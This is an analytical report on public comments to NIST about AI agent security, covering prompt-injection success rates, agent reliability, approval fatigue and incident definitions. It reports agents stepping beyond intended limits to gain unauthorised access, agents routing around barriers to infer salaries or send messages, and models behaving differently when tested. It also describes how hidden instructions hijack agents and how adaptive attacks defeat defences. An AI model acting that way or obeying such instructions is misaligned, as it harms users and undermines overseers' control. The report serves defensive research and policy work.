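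Sometimes the shared wording has a common source. The Frontier Model Forum, TechNet and CCIA all told NIST to combine "deterministic" controls or measures with "reasoning-based defenses". *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) had already recommended combining "deterministic security controls with dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". The forum, whose members include Google, linked to that paper.

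TechNet's and CCIA's filings have much more in common. Both associations compare the guidance they want to aviation rules, recommend the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect testing software, promote hardware-protected computing environments, ask for a national privacy law and urge the government to buy from several vendors. They could have arrived at one or two of these points independently, but agreement on all five makes it likely that they worked from shared material or heard from the same members. Each association may sincerely hold these views, but their agreement is weak evidence that two groups of experts reached them separately.

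### Why agreement between opponents counts for more

How much a statement reveals depends on how much more likely the filer would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader is 50% confident that companies need fixed limits outside the model. If a vendor that sells such limits would endorse that claim 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, its endorsement should raise the reader's confidence only to about 53%. A company that sells models has less reason to endorse the claim, because it implies that the company's product can't protect itself. If that company would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, its endorsement alone should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to about 86%. These percentages are invented, but the model seller's endorsement is in fact stronger evidence than the vendor's.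 A second vendor that copied the first one's text would add no further evidence.

Anthropic, which sells models and agents, argued against technical mandates, while the Future of Life Institute wanted mandatory incident reporting and asked NIST to treat advanced agents as untrusted until verified. Yet both recommended least privilege, sandboxing and limits that hold when the model fails. Despite its commercial interest, Anthropic wrote that no model "will ever be perfectly robust to all adversarial inputs".

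The admission also benefits Anthropic, since it makes customers responsible for part of the protection. Both filers may have relied on the same published research, so their views may not be fully independent. Still, it is hard to find a single commercial or political motive that would lead both to recommend these controls, so their agreement is better evidence than the near-identical sentences from TechNet and CCIA.

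The filers do not agree on how far AI systems should guard other AI systems. Anthropic uses classifiers (models trained to detect attacks) as one of several layers of defence. Mallah would allow AI-based defences only as a supplement to fixed controls, because an agent that can deceive a human evaluator might also deceive an AI one.

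## Checking claims that current defences fall short

Filers who want fixed limits outside the model usually argue that the model can't protect itself. The Frontier Model Forum called prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness in large language models", but gave NIST a link and no data. Other filers criticised approval prompts, agents' reliability and the tests companies use. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports most of these claims, often in a narrower form.

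### Where the 90% figure comes from

Others who share the forum's view cite adaptive attacks that beat defences over 90% of the time. Attackers keep revising an adaptive attack to suit a particular defence. The figure comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences.

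Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. They had typically tested them with fixed lists of known attacks or with weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead used a program that repeatedly writes an attack, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write a better one. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

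Results for two defences show how much the measured success rate depends on the type of attack. "Spotlighting" marks trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, while "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. On AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

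Nasr and colleagues achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences they tested. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, omits "most" when it cites this result and describes all 12 as jailbreak defences. In a jailbreak, unlike in indirect prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model break its own rules. The 12 included defences against both, so the figure doesn't describe prompt injection alone. *Beyond Pattern Matching* also cites a more directly relevant 2025 study, in which Zhan and colleagues got past eight indirect-injection defences, each more than half the time.

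Unlike most criminals, the attackers also had large computing budgets and, for some methods, access to the model's internals. They attacked each defence on its own, while a company could combine several. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Their result is a good reason to distrust a near-zero score from a fixed test, but it gives little indication of how often a doctored email works in practice.

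### A public contest against 13 models

A better source for success rates on whole models is a contest that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models over three weeks, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

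The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for work such as shopping or finance, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Software checked the action, and an AI judge scored the reply.

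About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. More capable models resisted attacks somewhat better on average, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance.

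These rates are far below 90% partly because they count every attempt, including early versions that the attacker later improved. Nasr and colleagues measured attacks after a search had improved them. The same model can have very different rates depending on the test method. For example, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a separate Gray Swan benchmark that used only strong attacks. The table compares its results with those from the contest.

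| Measure | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all contest attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Share of contest scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Share of 2,679 attacks, each successful in the contest, that worked in a rerun | 2.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Success rate of a strong attack on one attempt | 4.7% | The Decoder |
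| Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | 63% | The Decoder |

A vendor could quote the first row and a competitor the last, and both would be telling the truth.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would often have to guess. But the bound doesn't account for more skilful attackers. OpenAI later ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans. The contest rates also don't cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges.

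### How newer models compare

Newer models resist prompt injection better, but developers still report successful attacks. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the malicious text arrives through the chat, succeeded, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Indirect attacks, in which the instructions are in content that the agent processes, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Two months later, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). If the tests were comparable, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 2.87%.

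A company can truthfully advertise 99.99% resistance to prompt injection based on direct attacks alone, but the filers worry mainly about indirect ones. If a criminal sent one attack of average strength to each of 1,000 companies whose agents failed 2.87% of the time, about 29 attacks would work.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agentic safety were in robustness to prompt injection. *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in finding weaknesses, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4. Models have made progress, but the forum's word "unsolved" still fits in late 2026 in the sense that no developer has stopped every attack.

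### Whether damage matters more than deception

Anthropic told NIST that companies focus too much on whether a model can be fooled. It divided an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the harness that runs it, and the environment, such as a sandbox, that sets its outer limits. Anthropic wrote that most security testing covers the model, but that the harness and the environment determine what happens after the model fails. It therefore wanted companies to ask about "the scope of damage".

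Anthropic supported this with reasoning rather than measurements. One way to test it is to compare the same failure in two settings. Suppose a coding agent reads a project file with a hidden instruction to upload every password on the computer. At one company, the agent runs in a sandbox that contains a copy of the code but no passwords, and has no internet connection. At another, it runs on an engineer's laptop, which holds the keys to the company's servers.

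Suppose also that 3% of such attacks fool the model in either setting, that each success in the sandbox costs $200 to investigate, and that each success on the laptop costs $200,000. These figures are invented. Over 100 attacks, the expected loss is $600 in the sandbox and $600,000 on the laptop. A model fooled half as often would save the second company $300,000, while moving the agent into the sandbox would save it $599,400.

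*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), written by people from banking supervision, universities and industry, makes the same point about finance. It calls an agent with read-only access in a test environment "a different risk object" from the same product with live credentials. They want assurance to cover each deployment, since a vendor's assessment can't account for what a bank has connected the product to.

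Even a sandbox that works perfectly doesn't help if the hidden instruction tells the coding agent to add a security flaw to the program it is repairing, because the company will take the repaired code out of the sandbox and install it. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately included attacks of this kind, choosing harmful actions close to the agent's assigned task, such as marking the wrong email as read. An agent that sorts email needs permission to mark messages, and no access rule could easily separate harmful uses of that permission from useful ones. The company then depends on the model, or on someone who checks its work.

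Anthropic's argument is stronger for damage outside the agent's job than for damage within it. A company can cut off a coding agent's access to passwords it never needs, but not to the code it needs to do its job.

The setting can also change how often attacks on the model succeed. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These results show that a company can't apply a model's score from a coding test to an agent that browses the web, but they don't isolate the effect of the environment because the two tests also differed in other ways.

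### Reliability over many steps

Agents can also fail with no attacker present. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers told NIST that agents behave differently when they repeat a task, do worse when the wording changes slightly and often can't tell when they will fail. They had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues describe the research in full in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), whose published version covers 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

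Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks after excluding 24 with errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

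One of their 12 metrics, outcome consistency, shows how they separated reliability from ability. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five of its attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because its user knows what to expect. An agent that succeeds on three of five scores 0.04. In the researchers' example, an airline's agent approves three of five identical refund requests and refuses the other two.

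Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their average success rate. But outcome consistency stayed low, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

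The published paper corrects an error in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency, and it reaches the same main conclusion as the filing. Two benchmarks are still limited evidence for that conclusion. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, so a better harness might give better results. They also relied on an AI judge to identify rule violations.

Princeton University researchers also went beyond these experiments, writing that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure would probably need "three to five 'nines'" of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) and that no current agent comes close. They didn't derive the threshold, but simple arithmetic shows why each extra nine matters. If a job takes 100 steps, each with the same chance of success, and any failure ruins the job, the chance of completing it is the success rate for one step raised to the 100th power.

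| Success rate per step | Chance that 100 independent steps all succeed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.9% |

"Independent" means that the result of one step doesn't change the odds for the others, but real failures tend to cluster. If half of all jobs are easy, with no failures, and half are hard, with 98% success per step, the average success rate per step is still 99%, but 57% of jobs finish without an error instead of 37%. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes would do even better. But the success rate may fall as a session grows longer, and the researchers list errors building up over long sessions as an open problem.

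The same calculation applies to attacks. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, again assuming that a failure doesn't change the odds of the next try.

The strong-attack results for Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit that assumption. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100. The Decoder gives the measured rates as 33.6% and 63% (the match with the earlier 63% is a coincidence). Attacks probably fail almost every time in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. The simple formula therefore tends to overstate the danger from repeated attacks of the same strength, but it can understate the danger from an attacker who learns from each failure.

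High reliability is also hard to demonstrate. A tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. Five runs of every GAIA task give 825. Benchmarks of this size can show that an agent falls short of 99.9% reliability but are too small to show that it meets that level.

### Whether more approvals would help

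The Princeton University researchers called a person who reviews an agent's work a "reliability backstop", and Mallah's rule for irreversible and outward-facing actions depends on such a person. Anthropic doubted that more approval requests would help, because users start to click through them out of habit, which it calls consent fatigue. If an agent takes 300 actions in a session and the user spends ten seconds approving each, the approvals take 50 minutes.

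Anthropic backed its view with data on how people use its products:

- On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice the rate on the simplest tasks.
- Experienced users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted the agent more often.

Anthropic concluded that oversight "has not decreased, it has moved", since experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. That is a reasonable reading, but the figures don't measure how much harm users prevented, because the filing doesn't count the harmful actions that new and experienced users caught or missed. An experienced user may interrupt only after the agent has deleted files. Experienced users may also choose different tasks or tolerate more mistakes.

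The clarification rate doesn't show that Claude asked at the right moments either, and Anthropic acknowledged that Claude may not always do so. Rabanser and colleagues found that, on GAIA, models had not become noticeably better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they got right than to the ones they got wrong, and some of the most recent models were worse. The study collected these confidence ratings after each task, so it didn't test whether an agent would stop partway through to ask a question. Still, agents' ability to judge when they are likely to be wrong looks weak, and companies depend on that ability when they rely on an agent to raise its own doubts.

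Prompt injection makes this harder, because a hijacked agent may find nothing to flag. The agent's final summary may not help the user either, since the successful attacks in the Gray Swan contest usually left no trace in the final reply.

Anthropic and Mallah both want a pause before an irreversible action, and Anthropic would keep approval of individual actions as a backstop. They differ on who decides when to pause. Mallah would set the categories in advance, while Anthropic would rely more on the agent's judgement, along with plans that the user reviews before work starts. Anthropic conceded, however, that a model often can't tell whether an action is consequential. The usage data can't show which approach works better. A trial could, if it randomly assigned users to different approval rules, planted harmful actions in their work and counted how many the users stopped.

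Companies can already check their own records for consent fatigue. Hsu and colleagues would reject a bank's claim that people supervise an agent if the approval logs showed "reflexive acceptance". One employee approving 400 requests in a row, each within two seconds, would probably count as reflexive acceptance.

The effectiveness of automatic checks is also hard to measure. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the check that replaced approval prompts by default in Claude Code in mid-August 2026 let through no attacks in a test Anthropic commissioned, but roughly 60 to 80% in a researcher's small targeted test.

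### The lack of an agreed measure

Anthropic told NIST that agent security is improving but that "there is no agreed-upon way to measure by how much". The Frontier Model Forum asked for repeatable ways to measure both reliability and resistance to prompt injection. By late 2026 there were many measurements, but they were hard to compare.

Part of the problem is that a model's ranking depends on the choice of test. Conley and Chang (2026), researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, found in *Proprietary Problems* that tests using one message ranked the same models differently from tests that continue over several. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists other choices that can change an agent's ranking, including the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. A buyer therefore can't tell from a ranking alone whether the higher-ranked model would also do better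 on the buyer's own work.

Attacks are hard to count because many can be near-copies of one another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may hold one attack many times over. The organisers of the Gray Swan contest removed exact duplicates, but Dziemian and colleagues still found 63 successful entries, all by one participant, that differed only slightly. Together, these entries worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Counting them as 63 separate weaknesses would exaggerate the number of problems to fix, but a single count would hide how widely the attack worked.

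Defences for web-browsing agents have been tested less thoroughly. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive evaluation in this area as "limited in scope". In its tests, an attacker could change a web page and try it on the defended agent up to ten times, far fewer attempts than Nasr and colleagues allowed.

The more realistic tests that Anthropic asked for have begun to appear. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the Gray Swan contest through August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, which would test more of the system that customers buy.

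In finance, Hsu and colleagues propose a standard profile for each deployed agent. A bank would record how independently the agent works, where it operates, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. Each entry would lead to a test that the agent could fail, and a major change, such as a new model, could void the result. The proposal is still a working draft, and banks have no official substitute because US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

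Without a standard, two attack success rates are comparable only if the testers used similar attacks, the same number of attempts, the same setting and the same safeguards. Many published rates come with only some of these details.

### When agents rely on other agents

The comments contained the least evidence about systems in which several agents work together. Princeton University researchers warned that one agent can build on another's mistake, and said it is an open question when such errors grow and when they fade. Anthropic described the risks most fully but gave no measurements.

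Suppose a company uses one agent to read suppliers' emails, a second to plan payments and a third to make them. A criminal hijacks the first agent with a hidden instruction, and the hijacked agent tells the second that a supplier has changed banks. The second agent might have distrusted this claim in an email, but it may accept it from another agent. Anthropic compared this to a promotion for the attacker, whose words gain authority as they pass from agent to agent.

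It can also be unclear whose permissions apply when one agent calls another. If the planning agent asks the payment agent for help, the payment agent could act with its own permissions, the planner's or some combination. If it then calls a fourth agent, it might pass those permissions on. Anthropic said that companies in regulated industries were already asking how this should work, and that the right answer depends on the design.

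Agents can also create a false consensus. Suppose the company adds three reviewing agents, each of which misses 10% of fraudulent payments. All three would miss only one fraudulent payment in 1,000 if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten if they used the same model and always made the same mistakes.

Using three different models might not fix this. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model they tested, with success rates of 44 to 81%. They tested agents doing a task rather than agents checking one another, so the rates don't apply directly here, but the results still make it unsafe to assume that different models fail independently.

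Splitting work between agents can also make a system safer. The agent that reads emails could have no tools and pass on only an invoice number, an amount and an account number in a fixed format. A hidden instruction could still change the account number, but it couldn't reach the payment agent as free text. Anthropic noted this benefit of isolating untrusted content, but argued that it was too early to prescribe particular designs. The Frontier Model Forum thought the lack of guidance was a significant gap. NIST could address both concerns for now by asking companies to record which agents can instruct which others and whose credentials each agent uses, as Hsu and colleagues suggest for banks.

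## Harm without an attacker and the official definition of an incident

A company could record every permission its agents hold and still suffer harm from one that never exceeds them. Anthropic told NIST that existing frameworks cover outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse it. They don't cover an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and does something harmful anyway. Anthropic gave three examples:

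- **Deleted emails.** A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person. The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either.
- **The calendar message.** An agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by writing it into the description of a calendar invitation.
- **Inferred salaries.** A company has barred an agent from its HR system. The agent works out what employees earn from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

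Suppose the mailbox holds 600 emails from the last month and 400 from that person, with 30 in both groups. The user expected to lose 30 emails but lost 970. Anthropic says its examples are not user errors, but this one is debatable because the agent followed the more natural reading of the instruction.

In each case the agent found a way to do its task that the user had not spelled out, which is also what makes agents useful. For example, a colleague might welcome a calendar note saying that a meeting has moved. Anthropic pointed out that whether an approach is resourceful or unwanted often depends on context that the agent can't see.

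### The two parts of the federal definition

The official definition of an incident comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of SP 800-61, applies it to organisations in general. The first part defines an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of information or an information system. Anthropic argued that its examples meet neither condition, because the user had granted the access and the harm often lies in what the agent did in the world rather than in the state of any data.

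Anthropic left out the second part of the definition. An occurrence is also an incident if it violates, or is about to violate, "law, security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies". This part does not require an attacker or a lack of authority.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) also defines the security terms fairly broadly. Integrity includes guarding against "improper information modification or destruction", and confidentiality means preserving "authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", including protections for personal privacy. The table applies both parts of the definition to the three examples.

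| Example | Without lawful authority? | Integrity, confidentiality or availability? | Violation of law or policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted emails | Doubtful, since the user let the agent delete email | Yes, since the user lost information they wanted to keep | Only if a rule, such as a records-retention policy, protected the emails |
| Calendar message | Doubtful, since the agent had access to the calendar | Possibly, if the message disclosed restricted information | Yes if the company had banned the agent from sending messages, but probably not if it had merely left email disconnected |
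| Inferred salaries | Doubtful, since the agent could open every document | Arguably, if the company meant to restrict salary information and not just the HR system | Yes if a policy restricted salary data from any source |

The first column depends on what "authority" means. A bank clerk who is allowed to make transfers has no authority to send money to himself. If permission to use a tool covers only the uses its owner intended, all three agents may have acted without authority. Anthropic wrote only that such an agent is "arguably" operating with lawful authority.

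The last column suggests that companies could close part of the gap themselves. If a policy forbade agents to obtain restricted information by any indirect route, the salary inference would count as an incident. But the rule has to exist before the agent finds the route, and a policy is unlikely to anticipate every route. The loss of the deleted emails would still fall outside the second part of the definition if no rule protected them.

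The definition already covers some harm that agents cause on their own. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Such access fits the first part of the definition, whether or not a person directed it. The gap therefore mainly concerns harm caused by agents that stay within their permissions.

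A company that would call the salary inference an incident might still never notice it. Anthropic described the detection advice in SP 800-61 as aimed at unauthorised access, stolen credentials and unusual network traffic. An agent that opens permitted files with valid credentials would show none of these signs, so a new definition of an incident would also require new detection methods.

### Checking Anthropic's survey of NIST documents

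Anthropic said five NIST documents share a gap because none of them treats the agent itself as a possible source of harm. It still considered each document's scope reasonable.

| Document | Subject | Gap that Anthropic identified |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | Excludes failures that come from design flaws |
| AI 800-1 (draft) | Misuse of powerful models | Excludes accidental harm to public safety |
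| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Lost its draft wording on misaligned goals |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of AI models | Excludes deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61 | Incident response | Has an attacker in all seven of its examples |

The last row is accurate. The definition of an incident doesn't mention attackers. Nelson and colleagues use the words "an attacker" to introduce the seven examples below it, which include ransomware and phishing, but these are only illustrations.

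Anthropic's claim about AI 600-1 is also right as far as the list of risks goes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with advanced AI, commented on the draft in June 2024. MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) quoted the draft's phrase "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", which NIST had placed under the heading Human-AI Configuration, and asked for a separate category. It defined misalignment risks as those that arise when a system's objectives, actions or behaviours don't match human values, intentions or expectations. All three of Anthropic's examples would fit that definition.

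NIST published the final version a month later as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). Its Human-AI Configuration entry covers only how people respond to AI, such as by relying on it too much or becoming emotionally attached. NIST said it limited the Profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This limit may explain the change, although NIST did not give it as the reason.

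Two other passages in the Profile weaken Anthropic's claim that existing frameworks lack the vocabulary for this kind of harm. The section on privacy warns that models may infer sensitive data by "stitching together information from disparate sources", which closely matches the salary example. An appendix defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use, or malfunction" of an AI system contributes to certain harms, including those to health, property or legal rights. Because "use" is enough, this definition requires neither an attacker nor a malfunction. NIST's online glossary also includes a systems engineering definition of an incident, which covers any "anomalous or unexpected event".

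NIST therefore had some of the vocabulary, but it was spread across separate documents. The Profile is voluntary, and NIST acknowledged in it that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. A security team that followed SP 800-61 would have had little reason to look for a definition in the appendix of a document on generative AI. A narrower version of Anthropic's criticism is correct, because NIST's main incident-response guide still focused on attackers when Anthropic filed its comment, seven months before agencies published a new definition in October 2026.

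According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Microsoft made a similar argument, and both companies think FISMA and SP 800-61 don't fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. They don't give Microsoft's reasons or say whether it considered the second part of the definition. Microsoft's own filing, docket number 0399, is a better source to cite for its position.

### The Future of Life Institute's wider case

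In Anthropic's examples, the agent pursues the user's goal in an unwanted way. In the Future of Life Institute's filing, Mallah was also concerned about agents that pursue a different goal. He called such an agent a "synthetic insider threat", comparing it to an employee who abuses their access.

Mallah argued that conventional security would struggle to detect it because the agent has permission to be inside the network and has no colleagues who might notice a change in its behaviour. It could gather data and credentials in small steps, each of which is allowed. He added that an agent that can find its way around a complex organisation could also work out how the organisation monitors it.

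He supported this with published research in which AI models, in tests, acted against the wishes of the people overseeing them or behaved differently when they recognised that they were being tested. He wanted NIST to treat these findings as a baseline for its guidance. The findings are good evidence that such behaviour is possible and that a model's good test results may be misleading, but experiments designed to provoke a behaviour can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

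To detect the problem, Mallah recommended that testers observe an agent over a long period in realistic conditions, in addition to staging attacks on it. Mallah also recommended that companies treat a steady build-up of credentials, stored information and knowledge of the organisation as a warning sign, even if the agent has broken no rule. This could produce many false alarms, because any long-serving assistant learns about the organisation it works for. The warning sign would work better if companies compared an agent's access with what its tasks require, as Mallah suggested for the testing stage.

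He also described harm that no single agent causes. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, interactions between agents produced behaviour that he said none of their designers had intended, including the creation of new malware. Each owner could truthfully report that their own agent had not been compromised. An incident form that has room for only one affected system and one cause would not capture what happened.

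Mallah wanted reporting to be mandatory for systems above a set capability level or deployment scale, because companies have reasons to keep failures quiet. The reports would go to a dedicated team at an industry partner or within CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. He didn't define which events companies would have to report, though much of the cost would depend on that.

### Whether safety and security need separate reports

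Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, explain why some researchers keep safety reports separate from security reports. Safety work protects people from an AI system, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. A traditional security report is designed for cases where an attacker exploited a weakness and the system's operator was the victim. It requires details about the attacker, and patching the weakness usually makes another attack less likely. In the case of the inferred salaries, the attacker field would be blank, the victims would be employees and there might be nothing to patch.

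The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research and advocacy group, told NIST that AI safety and AI security are "inextricably linked", even though separating them would narrow the definition of security and limit what government oversees. It didn't discuss how to define an incident. Its main concern was that antitrust law might discourage competing developers from working together, so it asked for legal protection for collaboration on both safety and security. It also wanted the government to widen a 2014 policy on sharing cyber threat information to include patterns of prompt injection and signs of poisoned data. Both involve attacks, so this change wouldn't obviously help companies share cases like the deleted emails.

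A broad definition could turn ordinary product faults into reportable incidents. Suppose a hypothetical company's agents complete 50,000 tasks a month and users say 2% of the results were not what they wanted. If every unwanted result counted, the company would have 1,000 incidents a month. At an hour per report, that is full-time work for about six people, and the few serious cases would be hard to find among the rest. Actual volumes could also be large because agents still give inconsistent results on repeated tasks.

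A narrow definition can also make the cause of a loss harder to find. When the user finds 940 more emails missing than expected, nobody knows whether the agent misread the request or obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. If the company treats the loss as a product fault, it may not keep the evidence that would show which happened. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording an agent's tool use, messages and memory changes, and say that their way of describing an agent could also be used in safety reports. They also warn that EU law requires certain logs to be kept for only six months, which may be too short to catch an attack that someone planted slowly.

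A company can avoid both problems by keeping the same records for every serious failure, deciding later whether it was an attack, and reporting outside the company only when the harm passes a set threshold. Its internal records can then use a broad vocabulary, but the rule for mandatory reports needs to be narrow and clear. Anthropic asked only for the vocabulary and said it did not want a "bright-line test", because a definition can't settle in advance what a user intended or what the consequences would be. Mallah's mandatory reporting would need a rule much closer to a bright line.

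### Who is responsible when "nothing malfunctioned"

Anthropic wrote that existing frameworks have no category for "a failure where nothing malfunctioned". If nothing malfunctioned, the blame seems to fall on the user who gave the instruction or the company that set the permissions, rather than on the model's developer.

Anthropic's own filing makes that hard to accept for the deleted emails. The company trains Claude to ask when a request is unclear, and it wrote that agents can also flag bulk deletion of files before going ahead, even when the user's instruction could be read as authorising it. An agent that deletes 970 emails without asking has stayed within its permissions, but a safeguard the developer could have provided was missing or ineffective.

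Responsibility for the salary inference is shared more evenly between the company and the developer. The company left offer letters in shared storage and may never have told the agent that salaries were off limits. The developer trained a model that looked for a way around a barrier. The model may have lacked the context needed to identify the problem, but under US product liability law, a product's design can be defective even when the product works exactly as its maker intended.

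In its filing, Anthropic wanted terms precise enough to compare failures across systems, which could make its own products look worse. It did not ask NIST to excuse developers. Still, the phrase suits a company that sells agents, and NIST could describe the same events more neutrally as harm within granted permissions.

Mallah wants authorities to confirm that existing law makes developers and deployers liable for the harm their systems cause, and that the agent itself is never liable. He also cited an Ohio bill that would stop companies from using underfunded AI subsidiaries to avoid paying. He did not explain how a court should divide a loss between a developer and a customer who both made mistakes.

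NIST's wording could influence that division. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect its published standards to become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, even if they are voluntary. A developer could cite in its defense a standard that described these events as failures in which nothing malfunctioned. If the standard instead listed a warning before bulk deletion as expected practice, the person who lost the emails could cite it against the developer.

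## Comparing companies with academics, think tanks and civil-society groups

Academics, think tanks and campaign groups mostly recommended the same technical controls as companies. They disagreed with companies, and with one another, about obligations, such as whether companies should have to meet minimum standards or report failures. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, for example, comments on regulation "from a free-market perspective", while the Future of Life Institute wanted mandatory reporting. Averaging their views under "civil society" would not accurately describe either group's position.

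### Minimum standards and who would have to meet them

Some of the most demanding requests came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank. Its comment, *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026), asked NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for what agents are authorized to do, how they call tools, and how operators contain them and control changes to them. NIST would add these requirements to SP 800-160, its guide to engineering secure systems, and SP 800-218, its guide to secure software development. Federal procurement rules would then make compliance mandatory.

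The requirements would bind federal agencies and their suppliers, but not companies that sell agents only to private customers. Vendors that sell the same product to both government and private customers would probably meet the requirements for all of them.

FDD also wanted procurement rules to include "least agency", a principle from the software-security non-profit OWASP. Least agency limits how much an agent may do on its own, whereas least privilege limits what it can reach. For example, suppose an agent's only job is to prepare payments for a clerk. Restricting it to one bank account may satisfy least privilege, but least agency would also stop it from sending the payments.

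For the design work, Siskind and colleagues recommended a method from Idaho National Laboratory that starts with the outcomes an operator cannot accept. Engineers map the ways each outcome could happen, then redesign the system to block them. For example, if a benefits agency decided that an agent must never send thousands of payments to one account, a fixed cap on payments per account would prevent that outcome, whether the cause was an attack, a misread instruction or a badly set permission. The think tank acknowledged that the method suits clearly defined scenarios and that other risks need monitoring and human oversight.

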